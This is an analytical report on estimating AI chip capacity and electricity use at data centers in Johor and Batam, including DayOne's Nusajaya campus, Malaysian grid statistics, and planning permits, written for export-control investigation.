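Chip power is the maximum power of the AI chip alone. The server overhead is the ratio of the whole server's power, including its ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, to the power of its AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying a reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system with 72 chips. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74.

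Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and its standard eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. The server therefore draws up to 1,275 watts per chip, about 1.8 times the chip's own rating. Multiplying the 1,275 watts by 1.14 gives around 1,450 watts of IT power for each H100, so a hall with 50 megawatts of IT power could hold about 34,000 of them. Dividing 50 megawatts by the chip's 700-watt rating would wrongly give about 71,000.

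Epoch converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their speed on 8-bit numbers, the format that it believes most of the largest training runs use. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion such operations per second. This is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some calculations. Epoch halves the figure because training doesn't normally use sparsity.

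Analysts rarely know the chip type for certain. Epoch usually infers it from its own data on which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes the chips are Nvidia B200s. If analysts don't know who owns the chips, they have to guess the type from what was on the market when the building opened.

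### DayOne's Nusajaya campus

The best-documented case in Johor is a campus at Nusajaya Tech Park, close to the crossing to Singapore. It belongs to DayOne, a Singapore-based operator that was the international arm of China's GDS Holdings until 2025. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the chip owner as unknown and assumes two types of Nvidia chip, the H100 and the later, Blackwell-generation B300. Epoch counts ten buildings from the campus's second phase. It leaves out the three first-phase buildings because the region reportedly had no facility able to support large-scale AI computing before the second phase.

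| Date | Buildings counted | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 1–2 | 50 megawatts | 34,000 | 680 | DayOne's own statement |
| 22 January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 megawatts | 282,000 | 1,175 | Buildings 3–6 look complete |
| 2 October 2026 | 1–10 | 473 megawatts | 584,000 | 1,235 | Projection from the state of buildings 7–10 in April |

Between the first and last rows, power grew about ninefold and computing capacity about seventeenfold. Computing grew faster because Epoch assumes the later additions use newer chips that do roughly twice as much work for the same power. The first two buildings have 680 H100e per megawatt, the figure the formula gives for halls full of H100s, and each megawatt added after them has about 1,300.

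The B300 was a reasonable guess for buildings that opened in 2026, but there may be little evidence outside a hall to confirm it. A tenant that moved in older servers or ordered H200s would have about half as much computing capacity with the same chillers. The campus would hold some 320,000 H100e if all 473 megawatts ran H100s, and about 615,000 if they ran B300s. The choice of chip therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 1.9, more than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch gives for power.

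The uncertainties in power and chip type also multiply. The campus has about 230,000 H100e if all its chips are H100s and its true power is 1.4 times lower than the estimate, and about 860,000 if they are all B300s and its power is 1.4 times higher. Both combinations are extreme, so the true figure is more likely to be well inside this range, provided the halls are full of AI chips.

In the last row of the table, Epoch labels the campus operational at 473 megawatts in an entry dated 2 October 2026, but the most recent high-resolution image it lists is from 27 March. On 5 April, buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly complete, with some construction continuing at the edges. Epoch reached the October date by allowing three months to finish building and another three to reach full capacity. So 233 megawatts, almost half the total, is a forecast that nobody appears to have checked against a later image.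 The hall in Vineland was idle months after its reported startup date despite having all its rooftop cooling, so a six-month allowance for a finished-looking building seems sensible but far from certain.

Some of the early dates may instead be later than the actual openings. For the first two buildings, Epoch used the oldest archived copy of a DayOne web page that mentioned their capacity, and it notes that they may have opened before then. An industry directory, Baxtel's *DayOne*, records that a building called NTP-F entered service in the second quarter of 2025. If the letters follow the order of construction, NTP-F is one of the four buildings that Epoch first counted in January 2026, at least six months after it opened. Older chips were more common when NTP-F opened, so the B300 assumption would be weaker for that building.

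Epoch calculated the campus's $17.9 billion cost by multiplying its IT power by a standard $38 million per megawatt, about two thirds of which is for servers and networks. The cost is therefore not separate evidence of the campus's size. If the halls were half empty or full of cheap machines, both the cost and the chip count would be wrong.

### DayOne's own capacity figures

DayOne seldom gives a figure for Nusajaya alone, which makes it hard to compare the estimate with the operator's statements. Epoch reports that DayOne had 390 megawatts in service in Johor on 30 January 2026, counting both phases at Nusajaya and a second campus, Kempas Tech Park. Subtracting Epoch's estimate of 240 megawatts leaves 150 for Kempas and the older Nusajaya buildings. In late 2024 the equivalent remainder was 70 megawatts, out of a Johor total of 120. The figures are compatible, but they give the estimate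 less support than an independent check would, because Epoch used DayOne's total in judging the site.

DayOne's *Green Malaysia Data Center*, a marketing page, lists the certified capacity of the same two campuses as 390 megawatts in one place and 478 in another. The certificates are for environmentally friendly design, and the larger number is probably more recent. A building can operate before it has a certificate, so neither total shows how much capacity was running. Epoch's October projection for ten buildings at Nusajaya alone is 473 megawatts, nearly DayOne's higher total for both campuses. If the projection is right, DayOne must have considerable working capacity without certificates.

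DayOne's prospectus for a US stock listing has newer figures, but they cover all its markets, including Hong Kong, Tokyo and Batam. According to ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха более чем вдвое* (2026), DayOne had 675 megawatts in service in June 2026 and 962 on 20 September. This increase of 287 megawatts came during the period when Epoch expected another 233 at Nusajaya. The timing fits the projection well but does not prove it, since some of the increase could have been in other countries.

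Billing figures lead to much the same conclusion. Citing the prospectus, 郑 (2026) reports in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* that DayOne was charging customers for 666 megawatts at the end of June, up from 213 a year earlier. Almost all the capacity in service in June was therefore being billed. In October DayOne (2026) announced that the total had passed one gigawatt. But DayOne's customers typically sign contracts of 10 to 15 years and pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not, so some billed capacity may not have servers yet.

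It is also somewhat unclear whether DayOne's megawatts measure IT power or facility power. Epoch treats the first 50 as IT power, the usual convention among companies that lease space in data centers. If DayOne meant facility power, the two buildings would have only about 36 megawatts for computers at Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.4. That default seems about right, because DayOne reported an average operational PUE of 1.33 across its sites for 2025, and an average should be below the peak.

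### When the halls may not hold AI chips

The chip estimate holds only if the halls contain AI servers. For Nusajaya, Epoch relies on the report that the second phase could support large-scale AI computing, but a hall that can support AI chips can also hold ordinary servers. *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that DayOne's largest customer, which it names as ByteDance, has committed to 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video services and online shopping. Those services use AI chips to choose what each person sees, but they also need many ordinary servers to store videos and process orders, and the proportions are not public. Even a modest share of ordinary servers at Nusajaya would put the true figure well below 584,000 H100e.

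The purpose of a building can change quickly, as a project by the Malaysian utility YTL Power shows. YTL planned 100 megawatts of AI capacity at its data-center park in Kulai, north of Johor Bahru. The plan had two buildings, with IT loads of 20 and 80 megawatts, according to an analysis by the Malaysian research house MIDF reported by TechNode Global. The smaller building was to receive Nvidia GB200 chips from early 2025, and the larger was due for completion that summer.

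In December 2024, The Star's *YTL Power's data centre set to pay off handsomely* (2024) still described the project as a 100-megawatt AI data center, but added that YTL had not finalized buyers for 80 of those megawatts. Six months later, Choy (2025), in *Malaysia’s data centre project pipeline unaffected by alleged Nvidia chip breach*, reported MIDF's finding that YTL had converted 80 megawatts to colocation, in which the operator provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. MIDF attributed the change to rising demand and used the case to argue that many data centers are ready for AI without being built specifically for it.

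YTL did finish an AI data center, and EdgeProp's *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor* (2025) reported that it used GB200 systems. But an analyst who applied Epoch's ratio for newer chips to the power capacity in the original plan would have estimated about 130,000 H100e. The 20 megawatts that remained for YTL's own AI business would hold around 26,000, so the estimate may include 104,000 H100e that do not exist.

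The halls may also contain AI chips that belong to someone else. A colocation tenant can install AI servers, and DayOne's customers at Nusajaya likewise supply their own equipment. YTL's change of plan is evidence that the company no longer intended to fill those halls with its own AI chips, not that the halls contain none. The conversion removed the most visible owner and made it harder for export-control investigators to establish what is inside.

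Empty space is another source of error at Kulai. Webull's *The power of AI* reports that about 500 megawatts had been built and that tenants had fully taken up about 300. If YTL has installed cooling for all 500, an estimate from the chillers would exceed the occupied capacity by two thirds. That error is larger than the factor of 1.4 in Epoch's model, and counting the fans more accurately would not reduce it.

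### The license threshold in chips and megawatts

The chip formula can convert the November 2026 license threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into a number of chips and the power they need. An H100's exact TPP on 8-bit numbers is 15,832, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold. At 680 chips per megawatt, those chips need about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.6 megawatts for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4.

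Newer chips need less power to reach the threshold. Nvidia's specifications for its eight-chip B200 server imply about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, without sparsity, so one B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and 334 of them exceed the threshold. The server uses up to 14.3 kilowatts. Dividing by eight and applying Epoch's IT overhead gives about 2 kilowatts per chip, or about 0.7 megawatts for 334 chips. Epoch's ratio for the later Nusajaya buildings, where it assumes B300s, implies slightly less, about 0.6 megawatts. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing, the power needed to reach it will keep falling as chips become more efficient.

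Cooling estimates are far too coarse to detect a customer renting 758 H100s inside a large building. Each of the seven towers at Omaha can remove about 30 megawatts of heat, enough for more than twenty such customers. At a site that Epoch's model puts at 50 megawatts, the 80% range runs from 36 to 70, a width about thirty times the threshold. The model can show that a campus like Nusajaya has room for hundreds of customers above the threshold, but not whether it has any.

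Cooling estimates are better for ruling out a hall than for confirming that it exceeds the threshold. A small hall whose cooling can support only 0.3 megawatts of computing could not exceed the threshold by itself with B200s or B300s, even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4. But the rule counts linked buildings together, so an analyst would also need to know whether the hall shares its computing work with other buildings.

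Many sites above the threshold may never get an estimate. Epoch warns that the many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts are easier to overlook and could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. A site just under 100 megawatts could hold about 67,000 H100s, roughly 90 times the threshold, and newer chips could nearly double its computing power. Epoch accepts smaller sites outside the United States to balance its coverage, so it may miss fewer sites in Johor than it would with a strict 100-megawatt cutoff.

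Epoch's database also excludes, with some exceptions, data centers that began operating before 2024, to focus on facilities designed for AI. DayOne's Nusajaya campus has operated since 2023, and Epoch leaves out its three first-phase buildings. A tenant with 758 H100s would need only about a megawatt of their combined capacity.

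## Electricity applications, supply contracts and metered load

A data center's cooling equipment shows how much power its computers could use. The site's electricity company has a better figure because it meters what the site actually draws. But most published electricity figures are amounts that developers have requested or that a utility has agreed to supply, rather than meter readings. In Malaysia in 2026, the largest published total was 17 times the metered total.

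### From an inquiry to a running hall

A developer starts by asking the utility whether the local grid has room for a new site. Asking takes little money or effort, so one developer may inquire about several plots and build on only one. The developer then submits a formal application stating the site's maximum demand, and the utility's engineers study whether nearby lines and substations could carry it. If they could, the developer and the utility sign a supply agreement, which fixes the contracted demand and often lets it rise in steps over several years.

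The substation comes next, and eventually the utility switches on the supply. The load may be close to zero that day, and it rises over months or years as tenants install servers and start using them.

| Stage | Who holds the record | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Developer and utility | Nothing, unless someone talks to the press |
| Application | Utility and government committees | Occasional national totals |
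| Signed supply agreement | Utility, developer and its lenders | National totals, sometimes a company announcement |
| Substation under construction | Utility, contractors and local council | Satellite images, tenders, planning notices |
| Supply switched on | Utility and operator | National totals, operators' announcements |
| Load rising | Utility (from its meters) and operator | National totals, with no breakdown by site |

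Foreign analysts studying Johor rely heavily on those national totals because they usually can't request the meter readings of a single site, as a Malaysian official could. The totals come from ministers' answers in Parliament, from the Energy Commission, which regulates the industry, and from stockbrokers who meet the managers of Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the listed company that runs the grid in Peninsular Malaysia.

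The wait between stages has shortened. TNB's fast-track scheme had delivered 33 projects by March 2026 (The Star, *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth*, 2026), and that October the company promised to connect approved data centers within a year (The Star, *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid*, 2026). But a connection is only the last stretch of the network. The research firm BMI expects local substations and transmission lines to be a tighter limit than power plants, and says major grid projects typically take five to 10 years (quoted in Xinhua, *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply*, 2026). A finished hall with a signed agreement could therefore still be waiting for power, or receive only part of the contracted amount.

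### Megavolt-amperes, megawatts and load factor

Utilities often write contracts in megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead of megawatts. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall many times a second, and some equipment draws current slightly out of step with the voltage. The out-of-step part does no useful work, but wires and transformers still have to carry it. MVA measures everything they carry, while megawatts measure only the useful part. The ratio between the two is the power factor:

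Power in megawatts = apparent power in MVA × power factor

A 100 MVA contract provides up to 90 megawatts at a power factor of 0.9. Treating MVA as megawatts therefore overestimates a site's supply by about 10%, which is small compared with the other errors in this field. Adding up the ratings of a substation's transformers can cause a much larger error, because engineers usually install a spare so that the site keeps running if one fails. Where two transformers can each carry the full load, the total is twice the usable supply.

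Load factor describes how steadily a site uses power:

Load factor = average load ÷ peak load over the same period

Suppose a hall in Johor peaks at 40 megawatts and uses 25,920 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Its average load is 25,920 ÷ 720 hours, or 36 megawatts, so its load factor (average load divided by peak load) is 0.9. The load factor doesn't measure how much of its contracted demand the hall uses. If the contracted demand is 100 megawatts, the hall runs steadily but is mostly empty, because it peaks at 40% of that demand.

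Data centers run through the night, when offices close and factories slow down, so their share of a country's electricity consumption is larger than their share of its peak demand. Malaysian data centers drew 1,374 megawatts in August 2026, about 6.5% of the peak demand forecast for the year. In the second week of that month they accounted for a record 9.3% of consumption, according to the Energy Commission's chief executive in AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Using the consumption figure as the share of peak demand would overstate that share by more than 40%.

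### Malaysia's totals, from approval to meter

On 4 November 2026 Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That would exceed the energy ministry's projection of peak demand for the whole country in 2026, which Bernama, the national news agency, gives as 21.3 gigawatts.

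The 117 projects are approved and have a combined value of RM385.7 billion (The Star, *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other*, 2026). Only 55 of them were operating in November (Tan, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). The other published totals cover later stages of the process, and each is much smaller than the total for the stage before.

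| What the figure counts | Date | Gigawatts | Share of 2026 peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand of 117 approved projects | November 2026 | 23.5 | 110% |
| Electricity supply approved | August 2026 | 12.3 | 58% |
| Signed supply agreements, 59 projects | July 2026 | 8.3 | 39% |
| Completed connections, 36 projects | March 2026 | 4.5 | 21% |
| Contracted demand, as the government counts it | August 2026 | 2.35 | 11% |
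| Metered load | August 2026 | 1.37 | 6.5% |

The second row comes from energy minister Fadillah Yusof's answer to Parliament, reported in The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). If Fadillah's figure covers the same projects as Johari's, investment officials have approved about 11 gigawatts of data centers that did not yet have approval for electricity. The figures for agreements and connections come from RHB Bank, whose analysts met TNB's managers in July. The 8.3 gigawatts include the 4.5, so adding them together would count the finished projects twice.

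Fadillah also supplied the last two rows. *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (Sallehuddin and Yunus, 2026) gives his figures as 1,374 megawatts used out of 2,346 contracted. Contracted demand is only about half the 4.5-gigawatt capacity of the completed connections, probably because the agreements let demand rise in steps, with operators allowed to draw 2,346 megawatts now and 4.5 gigawatts at the end. TNB's statement in Free Malaysia Today's *TNB remains resilient, focuses on stable supply and value for rakyat* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes the 4.5 gigawatts as planned supply for future demand. An analyst could therefore correctly report that Malaysian data centers use either 58.5% of their contracted demand or 31% of their connection capacity.

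The number of data centers is a poor guide to how much power they apply for, contract or use. TNB counts 36 in operation and Tan counts 55, perhaps because many small centers never needed a large connection of their own. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), a regional body that monitors economies, lists 37 data centers in the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, with a total of 107 megawatts in 2024, or about three megawatts each. The full list, in AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026), has 115 existing and future sites across Malaysia. That is close to the minister's 117, but the capacity of AMRO's sites totals 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 23.5 for the minister's.

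Malaysia's planners don't expect most of the 23.5 gigawatts to appear. The energy ministry forecasts that demand will reach 49.8 gigawatts in 2050 and that data centers will account for 21% of it, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). Even in 2050, then, data centers would draw about 10.5 gigawatts, less than half the minister's figure. The same forecast implies about 2.5 gigawatts for 2027.

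### How fast the load is rising

The metered load is small compared with the contracted capacity, but it is growing quickly. It rose from 190 megawatts in June 2024 to 248 megawatts that September, by which time TNB had completed connections for 1,700 megawatts. By the first quarter of 2026 it had reached 1,050 megawatts, an increase of 117% in a year according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). That implies a load of about 480 megawatts in early 2025.

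Forecasts of how soon the data halls would fill have been poor, even from people with access to the meters. In late 2024, TNB's managers told analysts that use would climb to 60% or 70% of connected capacity by the end of the year, or at least 1,000 megawatts, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). The load did not reach 1,000 megawatts until early 2026, more than a year late, and by then connected capacity had more than doubled. TNB may have been optimistic because it had a financial interest in rising demand, but it probably also depended on what its customers told it about their plans.

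Hot weather can raise a data center's load without any new computers, because cooling systems have to work harder. The Energy Commission linked data centers' record share of electricity consumption in August to the heat, but the weather is unlikely to be the main cause. Heat also raises air-conditioning use in homes and offices, which should hold down the data centers' share. Their load in August was also 31% higher than in the first quarter, an increase that new servers explain more easily than a few hot weeks. At a single site, however, the effect of heat could be mistaken for new computers. If cooling and other overhead normally add a third to the computers' power use, a hot spell that increased the overhead by a quarter would raise the site's load by about 6%.

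The national total is also a check on estimates for single sites. Epoch AI projected 473 megawatts of IT power for DayOne's Nusajaya campus. At DayOne's average PUE, the campus would draw about 630 megawatts with its computers at full power, nearly half of what all of TNB's data-center customers together drew in August. A share that large isn't impossible for an operator of DayOne's size, but Microsoft, Princeton Digital Group, YTL and many others also run data centers in Malaysia, so it seems more likely that some of Nusajaya's capacity was unfinished, empty or lightly used.

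### Why operators contract for more than they use

A utility loses money if it builds a substation for a customer who never arrives. TNB protects itself with "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less. According to *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, every data center with a supply agreement is on these terms for its first five years of operation. If the agreed minimum were the full contracted amount, an operator with 100 megawatts contracted and 40 in use would pay for 60 megawatts it wasn't using. The actual bill depends on the minimum in each contract, which outsiders generally don't know.

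Operators accept this for several reasons, most of them unrelated to secrecy. A campus takes years to fill, and an operator that contracted only for its first hall might find that a neighbor had taken the remaining power by the time it needed a second. Large tenants also won't sign a lease without a secured connection. Even a full hall rarely reaches its contracted demand, which has to cover every server working at once on the hottest afternoon of the year.

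Operators also sign for large amounts of power to lock in the price, according to a Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project. The source told Mustaffa that the profit from doing so can exceed the penalty for unused power. The same source, who is unnamed and the only source for the claim, said that half of this capacity was reserved for Chinese clients.

Operators can also pass the cost on to tenants through long contracts like DayOne's, which charge for unused capacity too. Under such a contract, an operator would lose little if its tenants' halls sat half idle after the first five years, so it would be the tenants who had a reason to fill the halls quickly. The utility faces more financial risk. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* warns that shorter commitments from some operators make the cost of new grid equipment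 harder to recover.

Unused contracted power is normal in a young market, so it is weak evidence of undeclared compute. A large gap between contracted power and metered load suggests that a site is new or has few tenants, or that its owner is speculating. An investigator who estimates the number of chips from contracted demand will include chips that nobody has bought.

### Why figures for Johor conflict

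Three figures for the size of Malaysia's data-center industry in 2024 differ widely because they measure different things. Metered use was 248 megawatts in September. AMRO, using data from the property consultancy Knight Frank, lists 505 megawatts of existing capacity for the year, which is roughly what the operating halls were equipped to supply. The sites TNB had connected had a maximum demand of 1,700 megawatts, which is what they could eventually draw.

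Johor had 397 of AMRO's 505 megawatts, at 12 data centers, and another 899 megawatts at 28 future sites, for a total of about 1,300. DC Byte's 2025 figure of more than 1,500 megawatts is close enough to that total to suggest that it also includes capacity under construction or planned. DC Byte's figure is very unlikely to be the capacity of halls in full use, because the combined load of all data centers on TNB's grid was only about 850 megawatts at the end of 2025.

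A single document can mix the two kinds of figure. AMRO reports that more than half of Johor's data centers are larger than 100 megawatts. But it lists only 397 megawatts for all 12, and seven sites of that size would total more than 700. Adding the future sites brings the count to 40, but the listed capacity is still too low, because 21 such sites would total more than 2,100 megawatts. The statement makes sense only if it refers to the size each campus might reach when complete, including phases that the table leaves out.

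It is also unclear whether AMRO's estimate of Malaysia's capacity, 0.86 to 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025, refers to IT power or facility power. If it refers to facility power, data centers were using 85% to 99% of their capacity, which is implausible for an industry that opens new halls every month. If it refers to IT power, facility capacity was 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts at a peak PUE of 1.4, and data centers were using 60% to 70% of it. AMRO probably meant IT power, since that range is close to Fadillah's 58.5%.

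Application totals are even harder to compare. AMRO reports that applications for data-center power had passed 11,000 megawatts by December 2024. That same month, Hong Leong Investment Bank put them at 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts and listed another 4,700 for projects that were finished, under construction or under signed agreements. The bank's figures add up to 9,700 to 10,700 megawatts, close to AMRO's figure, so AMRO may have included projects that had already moved past the application stage.

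BMI's forecast is a more useful guide to Johor's actual consumption than any of the capacity figures. BMI expects the state's data centers to use the equivalent of 6% of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity in 2026, rising to 18%, or 30 terawatt-hours a year, by 2031. From these numbers, the 2026 share should be about 9 or 10 terawatt-hours, equivalent to a continuous load of roughly one gigawatt. This fits well with the metered data-center load of 1.05 to 1.37 gigawatts for the whole grid, most of it in Johor. The 2031 figure is equivalent to about 3.4 gigawatts, still far below the capacity that developers across Malaysia have under contract.

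### Batam's grid and the Kabil contract

Batam's power system is much smaller. Its utility, PLN Batam, is a subsidiary of Indonesia's state electricity company. An undersea cable links its grid to the neighboring island of Bintan, but the grid has long been separate from the main one on Sumatra. PLN Batam therefore can't draw on distant power plants to supply a large new customer and needs to have the generators and fuel on the islands.

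DayOne reportedly has a contract for 511 MVA, or about 450 megawatts, at Kabil, an industrial area on Batam's east coast. The two figures imply a power factor of 0.88. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the contract would support about 320 megawatts of IT power, enough for roughly 220,000 H100s.

In Malaysia, a customer of this size would add about 2% to peak demand, and few people outside TNB would notice. But the combined peak load of Batam and Bintan was only several hundred megawatts in the mid-2020s, so the load of a full campus at Kabil would be comparable to that of all the grid's existing customers combined. PLN Batam could not supply it without large new power plants, which take years to build and are easy to see in satellite images.

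DayOne's own totals show that its Kabil campus was not running at its full contracted size of 320 megawatts in mid-2026. The company had 675 megawatts in service in June, at least 390 of them in Johor. This left at most 285 megawatts for all its other locations, including Hong Kong, Tokyo and its older Batam campus at Nongsa. DayOne has since grown enough that its totals no longer rule out a full Kabil campus, and no public breakdown shows how many megawatts are finished there.

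Until there is one, the 450 megawatts should count as planned capacity. Because the grid is small, the next steps are fairly easy to follow even without access to DayOne's meter. If a few hundred megawatts of computing started up at Kabil, the published peak load for the islands would jump. If that load keeps growing at its usual pace, the halls are mostly empty or unbuilt, whatever the contract allows. The same test would not work in Johor, where many large sites are filling up at once.

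### What the shape of the load can show

An analyst who managed to obtain the meter readings for one site would know its size and when its machines were switched on. The readings might not show what the machines were doing, although training a large model does affect power use. Thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results, so the power they draw rises and falls. Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, reported in 2024 that these changes could swing a data center's power use by tens of megawatts.

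These swings are quite distinctive, but they happen within seconds. Utilities' billing meters normally record an average over 15 or 30 minutes, which smooths out the swings. To see them, the utility would have to install faster instruments or the operator would have to share its own readings. Operators also have good reasons to remove the swings, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. They can do so with batteries, with energy storage inside the server racks, or by giving idle chips meaningless work.

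A data hall used for training should have a flat metered load through the day, perhaps with sudden drops when a run fails or ends. One that serves customers should show a daily cycle, with a low point before dawn. But its load can also be flattened if the company fills the quiet hours with training or other non-urgent jobs, or if its users are on several continents and sleep at different times. Bitcoin mining and ordinary storage servers also produce flat loads. A strong daily cycle is therefore some evidence that a hall is not devoted to training, but a flat load fits too many uses to show that it is.

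Colocation makes the pattern harder to interpret because one meter may cover a whole campus. If a developer trains a model on 5 megawatts of chips at a campus drawing 200 megawatts, the training is 2.5% of the metered load, and ordinary variation in other tenants' use would easily hide it. Yet 5 megawatts is several times the power needed to reach the November 2026 license threshold.

The daily cycle in electricity load also can't separate Chinese users from local ones, because Malaysia, Singapore and China share the same time zone. Offices in China close for the first week of October and offices in Malaysia don't, so a dip in load that week might hint at Chinese users if it appeared year after year. But people still shop and watch videos on holiday, and training runs continue, so Chinese use may not cause a dip. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on real meter readings.

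Changes in load over months are probably more useful than the daily pattern. A single customer installing a large AI cluster might add 20 megawatts in a few weeks, while a hall that serves many small businesses usually fills gradually. An investigator could use the date of a sharp rise to narrow the search for a delivery, and could check after a lasting fall whether someone had moved machines out. Either change could have an ordinary explanation, such as a cloud company opening a new service or an operator moving a tenant to another building.

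### Power that does not pass through the utility's meter

All these figures leave out electricity that a site generates itself. xAI's gas turbines in Memphis are the best-known case, and interest in such projects is growing worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). If a hall took 50 megawatts from the grid and 30 from its own turbines, its supply contract would understate its size by more than a third. Its cooling equipment would still match the full 80 megawatts, so a large mismatch between the contract and cooling estimates is a reason to look for generators.

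Since 2024, a Malaysian scheme has let companies buy renewable electricity directly from independent producers. The electricity still travels over the grid and through the customer's meter, so adding a data center's solar contract to its grid contract would count the same power twice.

Malaysia may soon have data centers with no grid supply. The Star reported in *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026) that TNB's power-generation arm and two other companies agreed in November 2026 to explore an off-grid supply of up to 1,300 megawatts for a proposed AI data-center park at Gebeng, on the east coast of the peninsula. That is almost as much as all of TNB's data-center customers together drew in August, and none of it would appear in the grid's load figures. A plant that large would be hard to hide because it needs fuel contracts, licenses and a lot of land. A few megawatts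 of gas engines behind an existing data hall would be much easier to miss, and would be enough to run a cluster above the US license threshold.

The gap in the grid data could widen because, according to BMI, Malaysia now requires operators of new data centers to show that they have their own power and water supplies before they connect. Some may do so with contracts for power delivered over the grid, which TNB will still meter. Others may build generators on site, and TNB's totals will miss the load those generators supply.

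## Permits, company filings and leases as evidence of who uses a site

An investigator can tell how big a data center is from its cooling equipment and electricity meters, but needs paperwork to learn who uses it. Developers have to file a lot of paperwork before they can build, borrow or list shares. Johor's government also requires them to name their likely customers, but it doesn't publish the names. Most of what outsiders know about Chinese users in the region comes from journalists' sources and one operator's listing prospectus.

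### What a developer files in Johor

EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) reports that Johor formed its data-center coordination committee on 29 April 2024, and that the committee's 20 agencies review a new project's water and electricity needs before the developer can seek planning permission. When the committee first met that June, Bernama listed TNB, the water company Ranhill SAJ, the environment department and the land office among the members.

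The committee's checklist, PLANMalaysia Johor's *Borang Senarai Semak Permohonan Perancangan Pusat Data* (2025), is the best guide to what officials in Johor know. Applicants must name the landowner or developer, but need to name the operator only "if applicable". They must choose between colocation and "hyperscale", a very large facility of the kind Google or Amazon uses. They also submit a report giving the site's IT load and how much water and electricity each phase will need, and in which years. Anyone with that report would have the developer's own figure for IT power and would need a satellite estimate only to check it.

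Applicants must also give the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a federal agency that promotes the industry, a list of potential clients, including any that have signed agreements. MDEC should therefore have some record of who planned to rent space at each recent site. The list may be years out of date by the time servers arrive, and a client on it may be a cloud company that rents its machines to others. The checklist does not cover the type or number of chips.

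Baker McKenzie (2025) describes a framework that made the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, a federal body, the main agency for approving new data centers and expansions. The local council then decides on planning permission, which normally takes up to 99 days under PLANMalaysia's *Planning Guideline for Data Centre* (2024). A 29-day fast track is available in planned industrial areas, but only for buildings that the owner does not intend to rent out, so fast-track approval is modest evidence that the owner plans to use the building itself.

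| Approval | Main body | What the file contains | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| State committee review | 20 state and federal agencies | IT load, needs by phase, potential clients | State totals, occasional news of rejections |
| Planning permission | Local council | Site and floor plans, land use | Notices to neighbors |
| Electricity supply | TNB | Maximum demand and connection route | National totals |
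| Water supply | Ranhill SAJ | Daily demand and cooling method | State totals |
| Environmental approval | Department of Environment | Expected effects and conditions | Some assessment reports |
| Certificate of completion | Local council's process | Confirmation that the building is fit to occupy | Sometimes an opening announcement |

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Data Centres Under the Environmental Spotlight* warns developers that planning permission does not include environmental approval. If an activity requires an environmental assessment, a company that carries it out without an approved one faces a fine of up to RM1 million, and individuals face up to five years in prison. A finished building with planning permission might therefore be unable to operate lawfully.

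Many large data centers may never need a full environmental assessment. Johor's checklist requires an approval letter for developments of more than 50 hectares, while smaller industrial projects can submit a simpler form. Bridge Data Centres' site at Sedenak, which the national guideline uses as an example, has 145 MVA of power on about 16 hectares. At a power factor of 0.9 and a peak PUE of 1.4, that is about 93 megawatts of IT power on less than a third of the 50-hectare threshold. Rajah & Tann Asia points out that size isn't the only legal test, so some smaller projects will still need an assessment.

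Conversions of existing buildings leave less paperwork. The guideline lets developers put data centers of up to 25 MVA in existing commercial or industrial buildings, and a conversion that doesn't alter the approved plans can get a minor construction permit in 33 days. Under the same assumptions, 25 MVA supports about 16 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 11,000 H100s, which is more than 14 times the US license threshold.

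The guideline doesn't apply to sites of 1 MVA or less. Such a site would have at most about 0.6 megawatts for computing, which is close to the power at which a hall full of B300s reaches the threshold. The guideline also doesn't cover what happens in a data center after it opens, so a change of tenant would not normally require a new planning application.

### Rejections, water limits and the AI requirement

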